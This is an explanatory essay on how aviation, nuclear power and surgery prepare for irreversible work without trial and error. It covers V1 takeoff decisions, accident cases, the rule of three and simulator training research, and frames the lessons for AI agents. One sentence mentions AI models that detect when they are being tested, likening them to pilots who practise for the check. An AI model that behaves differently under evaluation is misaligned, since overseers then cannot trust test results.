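# How High-Stakes Professions Work Without Retries, and What This Means for AI Agents

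## Why some work cannot be learned by trial and error

In some occupations, one failed attempt can kill people or destroy something irreplaceable. Surgeons, airline pilots, nuclear reactor operators and space mission flight controllers all do such work. Many of their actions are irreversible. For example, a surgeon cannot rejoin a severed optic nerve, and flight controllers cannot recover the fuel from a mistimed engine burn. These professions have developed ways to prepare for a task without first failing at it, chiefly simulators, checklists, rehearsals and procedures that delay the point of no return. AI agents (AI systems that act through tools, for example by running commands, changing files or sending messages) now face the same problem, because they can delete data that nobody can restore.

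### What trial and error needs

People learn most things by getting them wrong. This requires a failure they can bear, feedback that shows what went wrong, and a chance to try again. When a programmer's code crashes on a test machine, for example, the crash harms nobody, an error message gives the faulty line, and the next run takes seconds. Strictly, a retry is another attempt at the same task after a failure whose damage was small enough to bear.

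People learn little from their own trial and error when they cannot recover from a failure. If a crew flies an airliner into a hillside, other crews may learn from the flight recorder, but that crew gets no second attempt. People who cannot risk a failure also stick to what worked last time, so they see few failures and have little to learn from except successes.

People can learn the wrong lesson from success. The booster rockets of the American space shuttle had rubber seals, called O-rings, at their joints. Roberto (2007), in *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen*, recounts from a study by the sociologist Diane Vaughan that engineers at first expected no erosion of the seals. After an early successful flight they found a little and treated it as an anomaly. As the shuttle kept returning safely despite further erosion, engineers and managers came to accept more of it over the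 years. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. In January 1986 a seal failed after a launch in unusual cold, and the shuttle Challenger broke up with seven people aboard. NASA had been getting feedback for years, but each safe landing seemed to show that the erosion was acceptable.

### Learning through substitutes

In his 1987 article *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability*, the organisational psychologist Karl Weick argued that technologies had become more complex than the people running them, who could not sense or foresee every way things might go wrong. People normally make up for this through trial and error, but they cannot do so when nobody can be sure that an error will stay contained. Weick argued that they have to learn instead through imagination, other people's experience, stories and simulations.

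Storytelling helps people know their system better, including its potential errors and how to handle them, according to a 2019 summary of Weick's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* on PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. An air traffic controller who hears how a colleague nearly put two aircraft at the same altitude can learn from that error without making it. Weick argued from examples in air traffic control and at NASA, but did not measure whether organisations that tell more stories have fewer accidents.

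Weick also joined a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that had begun in the mid-1980s to study organisations that run hazardous operations with far fewer serious failures than their hazards would suggest. The group called them high-reliability organisations. Karlene Roberts, one of its founders, names the first three in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California.

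Todd La Porte, another founder, and Paula Consolini set out the theory in 1991. They described organisations that are reluctant to let people learn their main tasks by trial and error, in Roberts's wording "for fear that the first error will be the last trial". These organisations cannot solve the problem by doing less. Closing the airspace, for example, would be safe, but nobody would accept it for long. The researchers found continuous training and constant cross-checking; on the carriers, a second crew member watched the first. In emergencies, people left decisions to whoever knew most, whatever their rank.

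Roberts acknowledges that the researchers chose these organisations for their good records, so they could not show that the practices had caused the records. Roberts also acknowledges that they studied all three organisations only after each had taken many years to reach that performance. In the 1930s, for example, American air traffic controllers followed aircraft with maps, blackboards and boat-shaped weights, and had no direct radio link to the pilots. An organisation that learns almost without error today may be relying on lessons from its predecessors' errors.

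### Wildavsky's case for small errors

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist also at Berkeley, thought that safety depends on errors, preferably many small ones. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and part of its core melted. Four days later, in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the editor of *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) argued against permitting trials only when they are guaranteed to be free of error. Such a rule would forbid everything new, since nobody knows beforehand how a new thing will turn out. "Without error there is no learning," Wildavsky wrote. First models are rarely reliable, and they improve as experience exposes their bugs. With fewer trials, there are fewer mistakes to learn from and more errors stay uncorrected. Wildavsky thought the steam engine would never have survived such a rule.

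Wildavsky described a balance between anticipation, which means preventing harm before it occurs, and resilience, which means recovering from harm and learning from it. To anticipate harm, people have to know what will go wrong, how probable it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Wildavsky and Wildavsky's *Risk and Safety* describes this as often impossible. Resilience requires much less foresight, but it needs large reserves of wealth, knowledge and organisational capacity.

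This argument may not extend very far into operating theatres or cockpits, partly by Wildavsky's own account. Reviewing the book-length version, *Searching for Safety* (1988), Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, notes that Wildavsky made an exception for dangers that people can predict well and know how to handle, such as an engine failure on the runway. Short also objects on grounds of fairness that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across a whole society, while the errors fall on particular people. The problem is clear in the book's "rule of sacrifice", which holds that a whole stays stable because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. A market can benefit from losing a firm in this way, but no one may sacrifice a patient on an operating table for the good of the whole.

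Even so, people in professions where mistakes are unacceptable need to find and correct their errors, and they have to do so outside the work itself.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a bleaker lesson from the same reactor in his 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*. He argued that some accidents come from the structure of a system, and that better training, equipment and backups can reduce them but not rule them out. He called these accidents normal for that reason, even if they are rare.

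The theory rests on two properties that Roberto defines. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system affect one another in ways that operators do not expect and often cannot see. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly causes changes in others, with little slack and usually one dominant way to get the job done. When a system has both properties, several small failures can combine faster than anyone can work out what is happening, and the operators act on the assumption that the situation is a familiar one.

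Perrow's evidence casts doubt on how much people learn from stories and other people's experience. In September 1977 a valve fault at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio caused a loss of coolant, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling too early. Operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake 18 months later. Davis-Besse was running at about nine percent of capacity and its core was undamaged, so the industry had a chance to learn from a failure that did little harm. An engineer from the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, investigated and wrote a memo urging a warning to other plants. Colleagues passed it between departments for months, and the company sent it out only after Three Mile Island. Perrow does not blame negligence, because utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year and only hindsight showed which ones mattered.

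Extra precautions may not help. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that they add complexity and can create new kinds of accident. Wildavsky was far more optimistic about technology, but he and Nichols also warned in *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987) that a nuclear plant's separate safety systems may interfere with one another.

### Objections to both schools

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) disputes both Perrow and the Berkeley group. It argues that Perrow's chart of industries does not match their safety records. The chart puts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining and manufacturing are low on the chart, but mines, refineries and chemical plants have poor safety records. Perrow treated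 coupling as a fixed trait of an industry, when engineers can largely choose it. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a controller's mistake and so, in effect, allows retries.

Leveson and colleagues argued against the Berkeley group that reliability and safety are different things. They cite the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. As its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced false signals that the software interpreted as a touchdown, so it shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact. The organisations that the Berkeley group studied also had unusual advantages. Their technology was stable, their staff understood it almost completely, and few of their goals competed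 with safety. An aircraft carrier in peacetime, for example, can postpone flights until the weather improves.

On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may call off a landing. Leveson and colleagues point out that this works because the sailor can use this authority only to move to a safe state, in which the aircraft goes round again over a nearly empty sea. Whether stopping is safe depends on the situation it leads to. At a busy airport, for example, a pilot who breaks off a landing can come too close to another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

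Their criticism of Perrow seems right about whether accidents are inevitable, since engineers can loosen a system that is too tightly coupled. But it also raises doubts about whether the Berkeley findings apply elsewhere. A practice that is associated with a good record on an aircraft carrier may do nothing in a hospital, so each profession needs its own evidence.

### How many clean trials show a low failure rate

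Even people willing to put up with some errors run into arithmetic when failures are rare. Suppose that every attempt at a task has the same probability of failure, p, and that the attempts are independent. The probability of n attempts in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which so clean a run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

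Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Before Challenger the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The rule turns that record into an upper bound of 3/24, or one loss in every eight flights, which is not much reassurance. (The programme ended with two losses in 135 flights.)

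Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A surgeon who performs an operation 200 times a year would need 15 years to complete them, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,700 trials. Even a surgeon whose true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 operations without a failure. A surgeon whose true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 would harm three patients on average over those 3,000 operations.

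People cannot learn by trial and error on patients or passengers, and real attempts are too few to teach much about rare failures anyway. They have to practice where failure does little harm. There they can fail as often as they need to, and can create in an afternoon an emergency that they might otherwise meet once in a career. But a run without failures puts an upper bound only on the failure rate during practice, under the conditions that somebody thought to include.

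### The four main substitutes

A simulator is a device or program that imitates the real system. Mistakes in it do no harm, so it allows learning by trial and error. Its value depends on transfer of training, which is how well skills learned in the simulator carry over to the real task.

A checklist is a short written list that people use to confirm they have done the critical steps or to guide their response when something goes wrong. It can include lessons from earlier errors, so nobody has to recall them under pressure.

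Rehearsal means going through a specific task in advance, such as tomorrow's operation on a particular patient. Besides building skill, as general training does, rehearsal can expose flaws in the plan for that task.

Staged commitment means dividing a task into steps so that people can stop or reverse it up to a known point. They make scheduled go/no-go decisions between steps, using criteria written beforehand to choose whether to continue or stop. Staged commitment requires a safe state to stop in.

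## The decision to abandon a takeoff

An airliner's takeoff lasts less than a minute, and the pilots commit to it in stages. Early on, they can easily stop. Past a speed called V1, they may no longer have room to stop, and it is nearly always safer to fly, even with a failed engine. The pilots know V1 before departure, so they do not have to judge at 150 knots (about 280 km/h) whether enough runway is left.

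The US aviation regulator's *Takeoff Safety Training Aid* (FAA, 1994) defines V1 as both the highest speed at which pilots can begin to stop and be sure of halting on the runway, and the lowest speed from which they can safely complete the takeoff after losing the most critical engine. Many pilots call V1 the decision speed, which is misleading because a pilot who starts deciding at V1 will already be above it when the brakes come on.

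### How V1 is calculated

The crew or the airline's dispatchers apply performance data that the manufacturer derived from test flights to the aircraft's weight and flap setting, the runway's length and slope, the wind, the temperature and the air pressure. The FAA's *Takeoff Safety*, a guide for pilots, describes the two most important distances.

The accelerate-stop distance is the distance an aircraft needs to accelerate on all engines and then brake to a halt after something fails. The calculation places the failure at least one second before V1 and the pilots' first action to stop at V1. A higher V1 makes this distance longer.

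For the accelerate-go distance, an engine fails at the same point, but the pilots continue on the remaining engines until the plane is 35 feet above the ground. A higher V1 makes this distance shorter because the plane accelerates on all its engines for longer.

The two distances are equal at one value of V1. Engineers call this a balanced field, and it allows the heaviest takeoff from a given runway. If the aircraft is heavier than that, the airline has to lighten it. With all engines working, the aircraft must also be able to reach a height of 35 feet with a 15% margin on the distance it needs.

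The stopping distance includes some allowances. Test pilots know they are about to stop, and they typically apply the brakes, pull back the thrust levers and raise the speedbrakes within a second. Airline pilots have no such warning, so the US rule that Code7700's *V1* reproduces adds the distance an aircraft covers in two seconds at V1. On a dry runway, the calculation also leaves out reverse thrust, which would help the aircraft stop. The allowances cover the time an ordinary pilot needs to move the controls, and the FAA stresses that pilots may not use them as thinking time.

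### What one second costs

At 150 knots an aircraft covers about 77 metres every second. Suppose that V1 is 150 knots, the runway is only just long enough, and the crew need all of the allowances. The aircraft is gaining 5 knots per second, and its brakes can slow it by 4 metres per second each second. If the crew start to stop one second late, they have used 77 metres of runway and must now brake from 155 knots (79.7 metres per second) instead of 150 (77.2). The distance needed to stop from speed v at a steady deceleration a is v²/2a, so the extra braking distance is

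(79.7² − 77.2²) / (2 × 4) ≈ 49 metres

The crew are therefore about 126 metres short, and the aircraft passes the end of the runway at

√(2 × 4 × 126) ≈ 32 metres per second

or about 62 knots. This is surprisingly fast for a delay of one second. The reason is that a braking aircraft covers most of its stopping distance while it is still moving fast. Here the missing 126 metres are only about 16% of the braking distance from 155 knots, but the aircraft would have lost 40% of its speed in them. OPSGROUP, an information service for flight crews and operators, gives a similar exit speed of 50 to 70 knots for a delay of two seconds.

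Most planes take off below the maximum weight the runway allows, so there is usually runway to spare. But pilots can rarely tell how much, and most recorded overruns happened on runways longer than the calculation required. The FAA therefore advises pilots to treat V1 as a limit no matter how much runway seems to remain.

### Fewer reasons to stop as speed rises

Airlines divide the takeoff run into a low-speed and a high-speed part, usually at 80 or 100 knots. Below that speed, pilots stop for almost anything. ICAO's training slides, *Takeoff Safety*, list system failures, unusual noise or vibration, a burst tyre and abnormal acceleration among the reasons. These stops are mostly uneventful. In Mumbai in July 2026, for example, an Air India Boeing 777 stopped from 60 knots on a controller's order because another jet was on the runway, according to Gajara's *DGCA Initiates Inquiry After Air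 India Boeing 777 Aborts Takeoff*.

In the high-speed part of the takeoff, the ICAO list of reasons to stop shrinks to an engine failure, a fire, or an aircraft that is unsafe or unable to fly. Stopping is itself dangerous by then, because the energy that the brakes must absorb grows with the square of the speed. They must absorb about three times as much in a stop from 140 knots as in one from 80. A burst tyre weakens the braking, but the aircraft can usually still fly, so the crew can take off, burn off fuel, and land slowly with the whole runway available. SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff* cites advice from Airbus to continue after a single burst tyre, without other damage, at any speed above V1 minus 20 knots.

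The pilots track these stages with spoken calls. The monitoring pilot calls out 80 or 100 knots, and the flying pilot must answer. This exchange confirms that both airspeed indicators agree and that the flying pilot is conscious, and it marks the point at which the shorter list of reasons to stop applies. The monitoring pilot must finish saying "V1" as the aircraft reaches that speed, since a late call could lead to a late stop.

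Aircraft designers also reduce the temptation to stop. Most modern aircraft hold back minor warnings, typically from 80 knots until the aircraft has climbed to 1,500 feet (van Es, 2010, *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?*). Pilots have to take seriously any warning that still appears in that period.

### Why pilots still stop too late

Van Es, of the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, studied takeoffs that pilots abandoned late in the takeoff roll. Pilots reject about one takeoff in 1,800, and almost 90% of these rejections happen below 100 knots. A long-haul pilot may reject one takeoff in 25 years, and a regional pilot about one every four years. Few pilots therefore ever reject a takeoff at high speed outside a simulator.

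Van Es searched a worldwide database for every accident and serious incident between 1980 and 2008 in which a commercial crew began to stop after V1. The search covered jets and turboprops of at least 5,500 kg and found 135 cases. In about 90% of them, the aircraft could not stop on the runway. The risk of an overrun is probably lower for late stops in general, because the sample might leave out crews that stopped late but safely on a long runway.

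In 1993 the industry released the Takeoff Safety Training Aid, which included written material and a video about the decision to abandon a takeoff. Van Es compared the cases from before and after its release.

| | 1980–1993 | 1994–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop judged unwarranted | 51% | 44% |
| Stop judged correct | 33% | 32% |
| Unknown | 16% | 24% |
| Reason other than engine trouble | 77% | 82% |
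| Crew decided before V1 but acted after it | 17% | 11% |

The share of unwarranted stops fell from 51% (32 of 63 cases) before the training aid to 44% (32 of 72) after it, almost entirely because van Es could not judge a larger share of the later cases. Among the cases that van Es could judge, the share was 60% before and 58% after. These judgements were also made in hindsight, and most of the pilots had believed they were right to stop.

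The rate of such accidents and serious incidents per takeoff fell by about 25%. Van Es could not attribute this to the training aid, because engines, tyres and maintenance had improved over the same years and more aircraft were suppressing minor warnings. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten.

The errors persisted partly because a high share of stops were for reasons other than engine trouble. Pilots have instruments that show an engine failure and a written rule that covers it, but they have neither for a loud bang or a violent vibration. On one takeoff from Frankfurt, a burst tyre caused the worst vibration the captain had ever felt. The captain concluded that the aircraft could not fly safely, and stopped.

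Pilots also need time to react. In a 1970 simulator study by the airline Qantas, an engine failed without warning just before V1. After the first call, 35% of pilots took more than two seconds to act, and 17% took more than four. In a later study, Harris and Khan of Cranfield University had pilots stop at various speeds. Pilots reacted faster as the speed rose, but more slowly again close to V1, where they had the least time to spare.

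### Learning from other crews' accidents

The training aid grew out of a series of accidents in which crews judged or carried out a stop badly. In 1989, the FAA and the industry set up a task force to study the record, and Boeing then led the work on the training material. A later edition of the pilot guide covers 97 overruns between 1959 and 2003. Of these, 57 were accidents, which killed more than 400 people, and 40 were serious incidents that could easily have been worse. In one accident, the copilot's side window came open four knots above V1. The crew abandoned the takeoff, and the aircraft ran into a blast fence and caught fire.

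The analysts found that crews had begun 55% of the stops after V1, and that in about 52% of the cases the aircraft could have continued and landed safely. More than three quarters of the aircraft had full engine power. The analysts also looked for the opposite mistake, continuing a takeoff in an aircraft that could not fly, and found virtually no cases on commercial flights.

Airline pilots learn by trial and error collectively. The FAA estimates that one in every 4.5 million takeoffs ends in an overrun of this kind. A short-haul pilot who made 80 departures a month would need more than 150 careers of 30 years each to have one. No pilot could learn the rule from their own experience, so the industry learned it from investigators, who worked out what had gone wrong each time and passed it on.

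When a crew continues a takeoff with a burst tyre and lands normally, hardly anyone outside the airline hears of it, as the FAA acknowledges. The record is therefore lopsided, and nobody can say how often continuing succeeds, only that continued takeoffs very rarely appear among the disasters. The lessons can also be forgotten. Van Es questioned a few European airline pilots some 17 years after the training aid was released and found that it was no longer well known.

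### Ameristar flight 9363

On 8 March 2017, a captain correctly abandoned a takeoff 12 seconds after V1. The aircraft was a Boeing MD-83 leaving Willow Run Airport in Michigan with 116 people aboard. The account comes from *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

The captain was training on this model under an instructor, who was monitoring. They had calculated a V1 of 139 knots. Because of strong gusts, they planned to raise the nose a little later than usual, at about 150 knots. Six seconds after calling "V1", the instructor called "rotate". The captain pulled back on the control column, but nothing happened. The captain pulled harder, asked "hey, what's goin' on?" and three seconds later called "abort". The instructor objected that they should not stop above V1, and the captain replied, "it wasn't flying."

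The aircraft had reached 173 knots. It left the pavement at about 100 knots, crossed about 290 metres of grass, broke through the airport fence and came to rest across a road. Everybody got out, and one passenger had a minor injury.

The right elevator, one of the two tail surfaces that raise the nose, had jammed in the nose-down position. The aircraft had been parked for two days beside a large hangar in high wind, and turbulence behind the building had slammed the elevator against its stops. The crew's checks could not have revealed the jam, because on this model the control column moves only small tabs on the elevators, and the tabs were working normally. It is also normal for an elevator to hang down when the aircraft is parked.

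The NTSB calculated that the captain would have had to brake four seconds earlier to stop on the runway. At that point, the captain had been pulling back on the control column for only three seconds, about as long as the nose had taken to begin responding on the previous takeoff. By the time anyone could know that the aircraft would not fly, it was too late to stop. The NTSB called the decision to abandon the takeoff "both quick and appropriate".

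V1 is based on the assumption that the aircraft can fly. When it cannot, stopping and continuing are both unsafe, but an overrun is the lesser harm. If airlines had forbidden every stop after V1, the Ameristar captain would have had to keep accelerating in an aircraft that could not leave the ground. But the exception for an unflyable aircraft also allows mistakes like the one at Frankfurt. The two captains acted on different evidence. The Ameristar captain had tried to lift the nose and failed, whereas the captain at Frankfurt had inferred from vibration that the aircraft was unsafe.

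The instructor began to reach for the controls, saw that the captain had already cut the thrust, and helped with the braking instead. The airline's procedures gave the decision to the captain alone, and the NTSB thought a struggle over it could have been catastrophic.

The grass beyond the runway was also there because of earlier accidents. After an overrun at Denver in 1976, the NTSB asked the FAA to require long, clear safety areas at existing airports. The FAA called this impractical and did not begin a national programme until 1999, after further accidents. Willow Run finished its safety area in 2009.

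### When the lesson fails to arrive

An elevator on the same type of aircraft had jammed at Munich in 1999, after gusts of up to 70 knots. That crew also rejected the takeoff. In response, Boeing told airlines to move the elevators by hand after winds above 65 knots. The strongest gust recorded at Willow Run was 55 knots, so the precaution did not apply.

After the Ameristar accident, Boeing created a new preflight check for jammed elevators and sent it to operators in a May 2020 bulletin. In October 2021 an MD-87, a closely related model, failed to lift off near Houston because both elevators were jammed. It overran the runway and burned, and two passengers were seriously injured. The NTSB found in *Jammed Flight Control and Failure to Implement Preflight Procedure* (2023) that the first officer had not done the new check because Everts Air Cargo, the company responsible for the updates,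 had never downloaded the bulletin. The operators at Three Mile Island likewise had not received the engineer's memo about the Davis-Besse incident in time.

Investigators in Germany are examining a takeoff that exposes another assumption behind V1. On 15 August 2026, a Vietnam Airlines Boeing 787 with 287 people aboard used up a 4,000-metre runway at Munich, according to Pilot Nick's *How a Boeing 787 Ran Out of Runway in Munich* (2026). Its speed briefly stopped rising during the run and then dropped after V1, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam Airlines crew’s account of what happened to Munich flight* (2026). The aircraft took off from the grass, struck its tail and some runway lights, and returned safely to Munich. The investigators' interim report records repeated braking from the captain's pedals during the takeoff run, according to Orient Aviation's *Investigators found brakes activated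 in Vietnam Airlines Munich incident* (2026).

The investigators have not yet established why. V1 is a speed, and the calculation assumes that the aircraft accelerates normally. If something holds the aircraft back, it reaches V1 much farther along the runway, and the pilots may then have too little room either to stop or to take off. The investigators also have no cockpit voice recording of the takeoff because later sound overwrote it, according to RTL's *Die Beinahe-Katastrophe von München* (2026).

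## What airline pilots learn in simulators

Few airline pilots lose an engine near V1 on a real takeoff, but they can practise for emergencies in a simulator, as surgeons and reactor operators can. The practice helps only as far as it carries over to the aircraft, and pilots can also learn the wrong things from it.

### What a full-flight simulator reproduces

A full-flight simulator is a replica of one aircraft type's cockpit, usually on six moving legs, with a projected view outside the windows. Many times a second, a computer calculates how the aircraft would respond to the pilots' controls and adjusts the instruments, the view and the legs to match. The calculation uses tables of aerodynamic data from the aircraft's manufacturer.

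The legs can move the cockpit only a short distance, so much of the sense of motion is an illusion. During a real takeoff, the pilots feel their seats pushing them forward for half a minute or so. A simulator gives a brief push and then slowly tilts the cockpit back while the view stays level, so that gravity presses the pilots into their seats. To imitate an acceleration a, it has to tilt by an angle θ such that

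tan θ = a/g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second each second. An aircraft that gains 5 knots per second accelerates at about 2.6 metres per second each second, so the angle is about 15 degrees.

Tilting a simulator cannot reproduce the heaviness pilots feel when they pull out of a dive. False sensations of movement are also hard to recreate. One pilot quoted in *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* estimated that training on the ground reproduces them correctly 10 to 15% of the time.

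The aerodynamic data are also limited. Manufacturers measure ordinary flight thoroughly but have far less data on dangerous extremes, so the simulator's behaviour in those conditions is partly guesswork. One example is a fully developed stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

Pilots return to the simulator throughout their careers. At American Airlines in 2001, pilots of the Airbus A300 had about 225 hours of training before they qualified on the aircraft, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004). After that, they had about 25 more hours every nine months, including two four-hour simulator sessions. The instructor can trigger a failure, freeze the simulator to discuss it, and run the scenario again. Pilots must also pass regular simulator checks to keep flying. Regulators standardise these checks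 to give all pilots the same test, so pilots know roughly what to expect.

### How researchers measure transfer

Transfer of training is easiest to measure with beginners. Suppose that one group of students learns only in the aircraft and needs C hours to reach the required standard. A second group spends S hours in a simulator first and then needs E hours in the aircraft. The transfer effectiveness ratio is

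(C − E)/S

If students need 10 hours in the aircraft without simulator training (C), but only 6 (E) after 5 hours in the simulator (S), the simulator has saved 4 hours in the aircraft, and the ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. A negative ratio means the students picked up habits in the simulator that they had to unlearn.

Researchers can't use real flights to test how well simulators prepare pilots for the worst emergencies, because that would mean stalling airliners. They use a second simulator in place of the aircraft. In an FAA experiment, *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, the participants were airline pilots qualified on the Boeing 737 who had never stalled one. Each group trained with a different version of the simulator's stall software, and then all the pilots were tested on a version built from flight data. This design can show whether pilots carry the flaws of one simulator into another,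 but not what they would do in the air. The researchers also gave the pilots a stall without warning, and fewer than a quarter strictly followed the recovery procedure from their briefing.

Accident records cover real flights, but they reflect other changes as well as training. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* (2025) reports that fatal accidents fell from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in recent years, and says pilot training played a significant part. Engines, navigation and warning systems also improved greatly over those decades, so the trend cannot show how much simulators contributed. Van Es had the same difficulty isolating the effect of the takeoff training aid.

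### Emergencies that pilots expect

In 2013 the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published a test of how well pilots apply their emergency training when an emergency looks unfamiliar. They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots through a stall, an engine failure and wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) in a 747 simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies followed the pattern used in training, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

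Geven explained that pilots in a drill already know which emergency they are about to face, so they practise the response but not how to recognise when they need it.

The emergencies that Casner's team gave pilots were both unfamiliar and unexpected, so the experiment changed two things at once. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) note that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots had been surprised. To isolate surprise, Landman's team gave each pilot the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without.

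The participants were 20 airline pilots with about 7,000 flying hours on average. They first practised eight recoveries, four of them from stalls, and repeated the last one until they got it right. They believed the next part of the session would be about illusions of movement. In one run, the researchers told them a stall would come at a landmark. In the other, the researchers asked them to use a scale near the throttles to rate how sick they felt, and triggered the stall while they were looking down. Half the pilots had the announced stall first, and half had the surprise stall first. The researchers then counted how many pilots did each of four parts of the standard recovery.

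| Part of the recovery | Announced stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose first | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose enough, for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen pilots took fewer of these steps when surprised, and none took more. Performance declined most on the essential step, lowering the nose, which restores the airflow over the wings.

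When surprised, the pilots also took about four seconds to react instead of two, though some of that delay must have come from looking away. Every pilot recovered safely, and on average they lost only about 190 feet more height than in the announced stall. Many had missed steps even in the announced stall, so their training had been too short to make them proficient. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that thorough training might have protected them from the effect of surprise.

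Surprise differs from startle, the reflex that follows something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) describes surprise as a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive, which can develop slowly and silently. It cites a count of American incident reports from 1994 to 2013, with 902 involving surprise and 134 involving startle. The pilots in the stall experiment reported far more surprise when the stall was unannounced, but no significant increase in anxiety. Their trouble seems to have come mainly from having to work out what was happening.

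These experiments suggest that a pilot can pass every check and still be unready for the same emergency in flight. Such a pilot has practised for the test, and the same problem arises with AI models that detect when they are being tested. Pilots have sometimes exploited predictable exercises. According to B&CA (2015), a business aviation magazine, they "easily cheated" the early simulator exercises for wind shear.

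### Varying the practice

A 2018 study by most of the researchers who ran the stall experiment tested a remedy. Twenty airline pilots spent about half an hour practising in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, which behaved very differently from an airliner. All of them practised handling engine failures and a jammed rudder. The rudder is the hinged surface on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right.

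Ten of the pilots knew which failure was coming and how to respond, and they practised each failure many times before moving on to the next. The other ten knew only that something would fail. Their failures alternated, and the timing, the wind and the side affected varied. This group took longer to identify the failures during practice, so an instructor watching might have thought that their training was going worse.

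In the main test, the right engine gradually lost more than half its power after the takeoff run began, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised similar failures separately but never together, and had not practised landing with them. As the aircraft slowed, the uneven thrust could overpower the controls. To land safely, a pilot had to keep the speed up or use little power.

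Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four in the predictable group lost control in the air. Three reacted to the loss of control by adding power, which made it worse.

The difference is very large, but the groups were small. The test also came shortly after the practice, so nobody knows how long the benefit would last. Three pilots in the varied group had lost control during practice and may have learned from it, but the difference remained significant when the researchers left them out.

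The pilots also faced an unrelated surprise, an airspeed indicator that read lower and lower, and the two groups handled it about equally well. The varied practice therefore seems to have taught pilots how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, but there is no sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general. To get this benefit in other emergencies, an airline may have to vary the practice for each one.

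### American Airlines flight 587

Pilots can also learn something false from a simulator. On 12 November 2001, American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300, took off from New York behind a Boeing 747. It twice ran into the 747's wake turbulence, the swirling air that trails behind a large aircraft. In the second encounter, the first officer pushed the rudder pedals hard one way and then the other, several times. This swung the aircraft from side to side until the load on the tail fin reached about twice its certified limit and the fin broke off. All 260 people aboard and five people on the ground died.

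The first officer had been through American's Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program, which the airline had good reasons to create. A review of large airliner accidents between 1987 and 1996 found that loss of control was the leading cause, and airline pilots at that time generally had no training in recovering from it. In 1995 the FAA encouraged airlines to add such training, and its examples included rolls beyond 90 degrees, more than halfway to upside down.

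The NTSB describes how American built an exercise around such a roll. The instructor told the pilot that the aircraft was following a heavy jet, warned of wake turbulence, and pressed a button. The aircraft rolled about 10 degrees one way, then sharply the other. To make sure it rolled far enough, the software disabled the pilot's roll and rudder controls until the aircraft reached 50 degrees of bank or 10 seconds passed. It then restored them over 1.3 seconds, by which time momentum was carrying the aircraft to 90 degrees or more.

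Real wake turbulence is much milder for an aircraft of this size. In the few reports that pilots of large airliners filed with NASA between 1988 and 1999, the estimated bank angle was usually 30 degrees or less and never more than 60. The delay in the controls was also artificial. A pilot who pressed a pedal at the start of the exercise saw no effect and might naturally press harder. In the real aircraft, the same push would have had a powerful effect.

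Six pilots tried the exercise for the investigators in 2002. On the first attempt, all six turned the control wheel fully and also used the rudder, five of them at almost the same moment. They then repeated the exercise with several prescribed combinations of wheel and rudder, from gentle to extreme. The average bank reached 104 to 107 degrees whichever method they used, so pilots could learn very little from the exercise about which technique worked better.

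The simulator's rudder pedals also moved too far, because the software made the simulated control cables too stretchy. At 240 knots, the real aircraft's pedals should stop after 7.9 degrees of travel, but the test pilots pushed the simulator's pedals between 10.3 and 18.9 degrees.

The NTSB found that the exercise "could have caused the first officer to have an unrealistic and exaggerated view" of wake turbulence and to wrongly associate it with a need for aggressive recovery. It also found that the exercise could have taught the first officer to use the controls in ways that would produce a "much different, and potentially surprising and confusing" response in flight.

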